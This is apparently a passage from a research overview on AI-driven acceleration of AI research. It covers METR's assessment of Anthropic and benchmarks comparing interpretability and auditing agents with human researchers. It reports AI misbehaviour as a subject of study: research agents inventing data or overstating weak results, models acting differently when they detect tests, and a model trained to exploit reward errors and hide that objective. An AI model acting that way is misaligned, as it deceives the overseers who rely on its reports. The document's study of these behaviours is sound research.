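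This does not contradict Greenblatt, whose forecast would change mainly because of what 4x implied about the models' abilities. It also does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been increasing. They note OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. But if the current rate were 15% and the average only 5%, nearly all the gain would have to have come in the last five points or so. A company could check this by comparing successive models. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could check whether switching from one to the other made its research 15% more productive.

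## How much faster a whole laboratory is progressing

Greenblatt's formula estimates a laboratory's progress from researcher uplift. One can also measure how fast a laboratory's models are improving and then ask how much of any change is due to AI. This tests the second premise more directly, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of what a line of code or an hour of agent time is worth.

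### Comparing two slopes

The method plots each model's score on a capabilities index against its date and fits a line. To test for an acceleration, the line may bend at a chosen date t₀:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time in years, a is a constant, b is the slope before t₀, and b + c is the slope after it. The speedup is (b + c)/b.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published rates of progress on AECI, its internal version of the ECI, before and after two possible dates for a change in trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speedup of 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a speedup of 4.28 times.

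Most of the difference comes from a single model. On Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the old pace, 8 points took about six months. Placing the break later spreads that gain over less time, which makes the new slope look steeper.

The points aren't a fixed unit, either. Nobody can directly measure how much harder one benchmark task is than another, so the calculation has to assume how difficulty is distributed. If it treats the hardest tasks as only slightly harder than the rest, solving them adds few points and recent progress looks slower. The scores also depend on which benchmarks are included. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier scores, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that all the values on the graph shifted slightly.

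### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR applied this method with much better data than outsiders usually have. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, forecasts for a future model, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

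METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit from a finding that its models were improving quickly, so METR's financial independence matters.

Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR used that whole period as its baseline, though some accounts say "a year earlier". At that rate, the models improved as much in the year after October 2025 as they would have in about two years at the earlier pace.

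| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Index slope since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index slope under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index slope with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of the team | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise them) |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Different assumptions about task difficulty produce speedups ranging from 1.1, which would hardly be an acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

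METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others could distort the comparison. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a recovery from an unusually low baseline.

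The index therefore supports some acceleration but can't establish that it was twofold. METR's judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. Brinsa describes one piece that METR could discuss. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant but less than twofold speedup from AI. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

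### A jump or a faster pace

A single large improvement can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's index usually rises by 15 points a year, but one model adds an extra 8. The index gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, then 15 again the next year. Nobody can tell whether the pace has changed until later models arrive.

This was the position after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, landed on the old trend. That was compatible with a one-off jump, though Mythos Preview had also had little time to help anyone build a better Opus. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue in the autumn that Mythos Preview was a jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds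 better AI.)

That argument is much weaker once the unreleased models are included, because they add several scores from after the jump, and these keep rising faster than the old trend. Including the most recent scores raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones because it knew when each had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. People who follow only public launches miss these dates, and a model may have been helping with research for some time before its launch.

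A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. New models take time to affect research, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably different versions of the same underlying models, in which case the graph contains less independent evidence than its number of points suggests.

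dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's pace had reached about twice the old rate by autumn but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. A single break in October 2025 can't show this, because it fits one slope to the whole period. It is also possible that noisy scores happen to fit what people already expected, as dprkay acknowledges. Still, a pure jump now looks unlikely. The public data are better explained by a faster pace, with or without a jump, and a speedup of 1.6 or 1.7 is about as defensible as 1.9.

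The index may also miss improvements that matter for research. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above the company's best earlier model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this is only about a month's progress, yet Anthropic found the model noticeably better for internal use. Model 2 also did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't given Model 2 the usual range of general skills because it intended to use the model only internally. A laboratory that builds models for its own researchers could therefore speed up its research with little change in its index score.

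### What readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reports that it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

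Cotra, Mowshowitz and dprkay each identify some of the gaps:

| Conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | Index scores, including those of unreleased models | A wide range of other evidence for acceleration |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | METR's estimate and comments from researchers | METR's reasons, and one researcher's preferred non-AI explanation |
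| No clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers can therefore redraw the trend lines, try other starting dates and leave out particular models, but they cannot check METR's reasons for thinking AI is responsible. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, so she is also relying on her colleagues' judgement on this question.

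Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, since evidence about what sped up a laboratory's research may well include the methods used. But it means companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence that is most useful for judging an acceleration.

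More disclosure might not settle how much AI contributed. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about this, even though they had access to far more than METR could publish. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called the estimate substantially uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, combines this estimate with the twofold pace to get a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. That was far higher than the forecasters had expected from their earlier model.

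The 1.7 is what one gets by assuming that the causes of the speedup multiply. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. These multiply to 2. If the causes add instead, AI supplies 80% of the extra progress and the speedup due to AI is 1.8. The choice matters much less than the inputs:

| Overall speedup | Share due to AI | Speedup due to AI, if causes multiply |
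|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.41 |

By Greenblatt's formula, even a 1.7-fold speedup in a laboratory's overall progress would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift for the second quarter of 2026 is 2.5, which gives an overall speedup of only 1.44. Either uplift rose quickly between then and October, or one of the estimates is wrong.

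Cotra guesses that a higher labour uplift, about 10, is needed today for AI to double overall progress. She reasons that Anthropic would have to find better methods two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more uplift.

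Cotra notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra describes her own estimate as very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff were also estimating how much faster they did their own work, which can be several times higher than the gain in value.

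### Other possible causes

METR could compare Anthropic only with its own past, because no comparable laboratory went without AI over the same period. Some of the speedup could therefore be due to other changes around October 2025.

Growth in computing power could explain the steeper trend only if it sped up after October 2025, because growth at the earlier rate is already part of the old slope. METR, which saw the data, was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain the change.

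That finding concerns training compute. More computing power for experiments could still have helped researchers find better algorithms, even if training runs grew no faster than before.

Ruling out larger training runs as the cause of the acceleration also doesn't show that AI caused it. People were improving algorithms long before AI could help them much. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people responsible.

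Hiring is harder to dismiss as a cause of the speedup. According to dprkay, of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. As with computing power, steady growth in staff would already be part of the old trend, so hiring could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic was hiring faster than before or hiring better people. METR had the staffing data and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

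The most specific alternative explanation comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who proposed it in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR published its assessment. On Epoch's public index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The speedup came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to coding agents, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, a year later.

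METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then. In METR's account, the original causes must have faded while AI took their place, leaving the pace about the same or somewhat higher. The company logs fit this timing, because the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led rose steeply between February and August. But the logs can't show how fast progress would have been without AI.

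The continued fast pace is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI's progress stayed at its new rate after 2024 without much help from agents at first, so a change in training methods can have a lasting effect. A further increase in pace would be better evidence for the AI explanation, particularly if reinforcement learning had little room left to grow. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses too much of the training compute for its share to double again. Both explanations could also be right, because agents may have helped Anthropic get more out of reinforcement learning.

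METR's interviews make some contribution from AI very likely. Brinsa describes a researcher who told METR that, before AI, coding up an idea could take one or two days, so people left some experiments undone. With AI, they tried far more ideas. Staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. These accounts show how AI could speed up a laboratory, though the extra experiments may be less promising than the ones people chose when each took a day's work.

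Commentators disagreed about how surprising the assessment was. Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in a system card six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Lorica thought the central finding was significant despite the redactions. The public evidence justifies believing that Anthropic's progress has accelerated and that AI is one of the causes. The 80% figure deserves less confidence, because accepting it means relying almost entirely on METR's judgement.

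### Well-specified tasks and research

The index consists of benchmarks, which need tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Research also involves choosing which experiment to run next. That choice rarely has a checkable answer, and it can stay open even after an experiment with a clean result. A laboratory's models may therefore improve twice as fast on the benchmarks without improving twice as fast at research.

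The shape of the trend may also be partly due to how benchmark designers and model developers react to each other's work, which dprkay suggests may tend to make index scores form straight lines. If designers replace solved tasks with ones just beyond what the best models can do, the index will partly reflect the difficulty they chose.

The index measures how quickly Anthropic is making its models more capable, not how quickly alignment research is progressing. Its slope could double whether alignment research had sped up just as much or not at all. The same AI tools may have helped the researcher testing her lie detector, but a better detector would not raise the company's score.

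Anthropic could test more directly whether AI is responsible for the faster progress by giving a new internal model to some teams, chosen at random, a few weeks before others. It could then compare how many useful improvements each group found, as judged by people who didn't know which group had the model. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because teams share code and results and need time to learn how to use a new model. The experiment would also slow the company down somewhat, but it would provide the control group that METR's assessment lacked.

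## AI agents that explain the inside of a model, compared with human researchers

The third premise, that gains in general machine learning work carry over to alignment work, has to be tested on alignment work. Interpretability is a good place to start because AI systems and people have attempted the same problems there since 2023.

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal activity to find out how it produces its answers. They study neurons (units that each output one number, called an activation), learned features (patterns across many neurons that a second network learns to detect) and circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together).

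### Explaining a neuron and scoring the explanation

The first large attempt to automate this was by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. OpenAI, where they worked, presented this as a step towards automating alignment research itself. The method has four steps:

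1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 passages of text and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these passages and the activations to GPT-4, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the explanation and some text to another copy of GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation on each word.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

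If a is the real activation and s the predicted one, the score is

r = cov(a, s) / (σ_a × σ_s)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that they are no guide to them.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo", and 0 on "France", "bread" and "run". GPT-4 predicts all six values correctly from the explanation "capital cities", so that explanation scores 1. The vaguer explanation "places" leads GPT-4 to predict 8 for "France" as well, which lowers the score to 0.71.

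Most of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, but they were contractors, so the comparison doesn't show how far GPT-4 was from matching an interpretability researcher.

Neurons were hard to explain partly because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which no short explanation could cover. In one layer, explanations scored an average of 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for combinations of neurons that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be explainable. Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activity down into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended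 automated explanation to these features.

### Vague explanations can score well

In the example, "places" scored lower than the correct explanation only because the test included "France". Without that word, both would have scored 1. A score therefore depends on whether the test contains near misses, and random text may contain very few. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague.

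*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations. It checked whether a neuron activated on all the text that fit its explanation and only on that text, and whether changing the neuron affected the model as the explanation implied. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the implied effect.

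Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal score of their own. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change when using predictions) / (change when using the neuron's average activation)

An explanation scores 1 if the replacement changes nothing, and 0 if it is no better than knowing the neuron's average. This score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

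One later method, Summarize and Score, tests an explanation by having a model write text that fits it, then measuring how much more strongly that text activates the unit than unrelated text does. Atkinson and Feucht report that the method's explanations of features in BERT, an older language model, scored higher than human ones. The test may have favoured the machine's wording, though, because the people had not written their explanations as instructions for generating text.

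An explanation can also predict when a neuron activates but miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the word "John" to a model's output for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces an agent that explains both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output.

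### An agent that designs its own experiments

In the methods above, people decide in advance which evidence the model sees. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that chooses its own experiments on image models. It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate pictures of bow ties on pets and on children, edit the tie out, and revise its explanation when the neuron's activation doesn't change as expected.

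Human experts described a quarter of the same neurons as MAIA, using the same tools. On real neurons, MAIA's descriptions often predicted which new images would activate the neuron about as well as the experts' did. Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Judges who saw the correct description preferred MAIA's to the expert's in 53% of trials.

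Another comparison from the same judging favours the experts over MAIA, despite the apparent tie. Judges preferred the experts to MILAN, an older system that labels neurons in one pass, in 83% of trials, and preferred MAIA to MILAN in only 73%. These percentages may not be fully comparable, because the experts described fewer neurons. The artificial neurons responded only to simple concepts, such as stripes, or a dog with a leash. MAIA was therefore close to expert level on fairly easy neurons, and it still needed a person to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few examples.

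Shaham and colleagues also tested whether MAIA's findings were useful. They took an image classifier that had learned to associate dog breeds with particular backgrounds, and had MAIA pick neurons that responded to the dog itself. A classifier using only the 22 neurons MAIA chose was 84% accurate on dogs with new backgrounds, compared with 73% for the original. Vague explanations of the neurons would probably not have been enough, because MAIA had to distinguish those that responded to dogs from those that responded to backgrounds.

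Running experiments on a neuron costs much more than labelling it in one pass. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of features but affordable once a researcher has narrowed them down to a handful.

### Circuits that experts had already explained

Circuits are harder to explain, because a researcher has to work out what each component contributes to a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that human researchers had already analysed. In one task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent proposed a role for each component and ran experiments to test it, making about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

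The agent's conclusions matched the human researchers' fairly often, and Haklay and colleagues call its analyses competitive with human ones. But they also found several reasons to doubt their comparison.

Claude may have already known some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components and their roles. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the circuit. For other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

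One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but dropped sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore using the evidence, at least in part. Its accuracy at moderate noise could reflect either memory or an ability to see the pattern through the noise.

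The published answers may also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one, but the agent did not consistently find this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other passages, the component attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent loses marks for accurately reporting such a result, because it differs from the experts' answer.

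A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass, did about as well as the agent. Either designing experiments helped little on these tasks, or comparing final answers can't detect the benefit.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't treat the human answer as correct. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model, so a good grouping puts them together. On a standard measure of this, which runs from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored 0.01 to 0.30 higher than the agent's average across the five tasks tested, and were ahead on every task. The best of the agent's fifteen attempts beat the experts on three of the five. Picking the best attempt would normally be unfair, but a researcher could do the same in practice because this test needs no human answer.

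### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful human labels by using 84 small circuits that researchers had built from known programs. The agent had to label each component's role and work out the circuit's task, such as counting how often a letter had appeared so far. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the models on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers.

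| Model | Component roles correct | Tasks identified | Code that ran | Cost per circuit | Correct on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | own hardware | not tested |

Gemini identified the most tasks on the artificial circuits but got only one component right in the real model. It often treated a component as important because its activity correlated with the answer, even when removing it made no difference. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but a good score on small, tidy circuits doesn't guarantee sound work on a real model.

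The agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, while Claude's code nearly always ran.

An agent can also get the right answer without testing anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code and let it choose its own method. It identified as many tasks as their structured agent did, but it changed a component to see what happened in only 15 cases. It relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four it guessed the task from examples without loading the model. This is a serious weakness for an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a component causes a model to lie, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check a guess against.

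People wrote the reference answers for this benchmark and graded some of the explanations, but no human researcher attempted the 84 circuits under the same conditions. The scores therefore measure how often the agents were right but can't be used to compare them with human researchers.

### Finding the right feature

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. For each concept, the agents had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 in a Google model. They wrote test sentences, saw which features activated, and submitted one feature. Tan and colleagues compared it with a reference feature that human experts had selected.

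| Measure | Best agent | Experts' feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all features when the concept is present | 75.4 | 100 |
| Separating the concept from near misses | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Different agents did best on different measures, but Kimi K3 had the best overall score. The agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that distinguished a concept from similar ones. They did much worse on steering, where a feature is strengthened while the model writes to see whether the text moves towards the concept.

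The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The experts' feature scores 100 on the prominence measure by definition, though an agent could in principle score higher. Some of the reference features came from a public collection of features already used for steering, whereas the agents could only measure activations and couldn't test steering before they answered. The steering gap may therefore partly reflect the agents' tools. The agents were also compared with stored expert answers rather than with a person searching with the same tools.

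The agents could design good experiments but didn't always interpret the results correctly. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible set of matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). When working on the concept of a cat, the same model tested a promising feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it was responding to the letters c-a-t, and rejected it.

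Tan and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a general capabilities index tended to do better at this task, with a rank correlation of 0.8. This is some of the more direct evidence for the third premise, since it suggests that general progress improves interpretability agents too. But somebody had already chosen the concept and defined what counts as a good answer, so the task doesn't test whether agents can decide which concepts would reveal that a model was dangerous.

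### Time saved for a human researcher

No published trial seems to measure how much time these agents save an interpretability researcher. The studies above compare answers. Even where experts used the same tools as MAIA, the study measured the quality of their descriptions. Khan and colleagues report costs of under $2 per circuit, so the agents are cheap to run, but they don't report how long a person would need to check the output.

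Checking the agents' work may well take most of the time. The interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers all use AI tools daily, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) that human verification was the main limit on how many experiments it could run with agents. Its agents tended to be too optimistic, and sometimes presented weak results as meaningful, accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy that came from a bug, or invented data when they couldn't get the real dataset. Goodfire caught some errors by having other models criticise the agents' work, and it expected many of these problems to fade as models improved.

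Suppose that explaining one component of a model by hand takes a researcher four hours, and that an agent is right 80% of the time. If she can check its answer in one hour and always spots a mistake, she needs 1 + (0.2 × 4) = 1.8 hours on average, so she works 2.2 times as fast. If a proper check takes three hours because she has to repeat the causal tests, she needs 3.8 hours and saves only 12 minutes. Even if the agent were right 95% of the time, she would still need 3.2 hours. So while checking stays slow, a large improvement in an agent's accuracy could have little effect on uplift.

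Time saved can overstate the gain, as with Anthropic's 800 bug fixes. A person who spent ten minutes on each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons would need about 25 working years to explain them all. GPT-4 did it in 2023, but most of its explanations were poor, so the gain was less than 25 years of research.

Large-scale explanation may be more worthwhile now. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable after all, and calls for experiments on them "at agentic scale". A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used agents to write neuron descriptions and found that these could be used to predict how neurons behave. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons that detect harmful text. The neurons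 generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Human researchers may have more to interpret as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones rely on more neurons for each token, though these make up a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Automated systems can produce descriptions to match that growth more easily than people can judge whether the descriptions are right.

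Khan and colleagues' circuits would suit a trial of how much time an agent saves researchers. Researchers could explain some of the circuits with an agent and some without, in random order, and their explanations could be checked against the known answers to find any mistakes they had missed. The trial would measure the speedup in explaining circuits that someone had already located, which is only part of an interpretability project.

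## AI agents that write evaluations and audit models, compared with human researchers

Alignment researchers also study models from the outside, by testing how they behave. An evaluation sets a model tasks, checks what it does and turns the results into a score. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, points out that the work includes checking that the results support the claims people make from them. For a test of behaviour, there are roughly five steps:

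1. Choose a behaviour and define what counts as an example of it.
2. Write scenarios in which the behaviour could appear.
3. Run the model on them.
4. Grade what it does.
5. Check that the grades mean what they should.

To test whether a model gives in to users who are wrong, a researcher must first decide whether politely dropping an argument counts as giving in. She then needs conversations in which a user insists on something false, and a way to grade the replies. Finally, she has to rule out other explanations for a high score, such as the model not knowing the right answer. AI can now do most of the work of writing the conversations, working out how to grade the replies and ruling out other explanations. People usually still choose the behaviour to test and do much of the final check.

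Anthropic wants to automate more of this work because evaluations generally take a long time to build and can soon go out of date. This happens when their contents leak into the training data of newer models, or when models become too capable for the test to measure anything interesting.

### From test questions to simulated conversations

AI has been writing test questions since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues used language models to generate 154 sets of questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Many of the questions were short and had fixed answers. Crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than for comparable human-written sets. The questions also exposed a problem in larger models, which were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. AI had therefore matched people early on, at least in the quality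 of simple questions, though long conversations are much harder to write and grade.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates whole conversations. A researcher writes seed instructions that say in plain language what to investigate. An auditor model then talks to the target model over several turns and simulates the target's environment. A judge model scores each transcript on a range of safety-related dimensions, and people read the most worrying transcripts. In a first demonstration, Anthropic tried each of 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It has since used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

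A judge can save researchers a lot of reading even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts show a real problem, and that the judge catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. A researcher then has about 59 transcripts to read. She will miss one real problem, as well as any behavior that the seed instructions gave the model no opportunity to show.

Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic to counter this. Human-written tests have the same weakness, but a tool that produces thousands of conversations can repeat the same clue in all of them.

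Bloom is a narrower tool than Petri. It takes one behaviour chosen by a researcher, generates scenarios for it, and measures how often and how severely it occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report results for 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage over a long task.

### How closely the grades match human judgement

Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's grades correlate strongly with their own. According to Rubinlake, the check compared 11 judge models on 40 transcripts that people had labelled. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, according to Joshua Berkowitz. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a judge that ranks the transcripts exactly as people do scores 1.

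That is a good result, but with 40 transcripts the margin of error runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and picking the best of 11 judges slightly inflates the result. A judge can also rank transcripts correctly but score them too high or too low. If a person scores four transcripts 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the judge scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is perfect. But with a cut-off of 5, the person finds the behaviour in half of the transcripts and the judge finds it in three quarters. This matters for a tool that reports how often a behaviour occurs, although comparisons between models would still hold if the judge were equally harsh on all of them.

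The judge's correlation of 0.86 is as good as a person's only if two people grading the same transcripts would agree no more closely than that. If their scores correlated at 0.85, the judge would be as useful as a second human grader, but if they correlated at 0.95, it would be clearly worse.

A second check used models that Anthropic had prompted to misbehave. Rubinlake reports that Bloom told them apart from ordinary models for nine of ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and people who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Bloom may have been right in all ten cases, but the researchers had told it which behaviour to look for each time, and an auditor doesn't know that in advance.

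### Human teams and agents on the same hidden flaw

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe a game they ran at Anthropic with human teams. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also learned not to reveal any of this.

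Four teams had three days each to find the model's hidden objective. Three teams, which could examine the model's internals and search its training data, found it. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents to investigate. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

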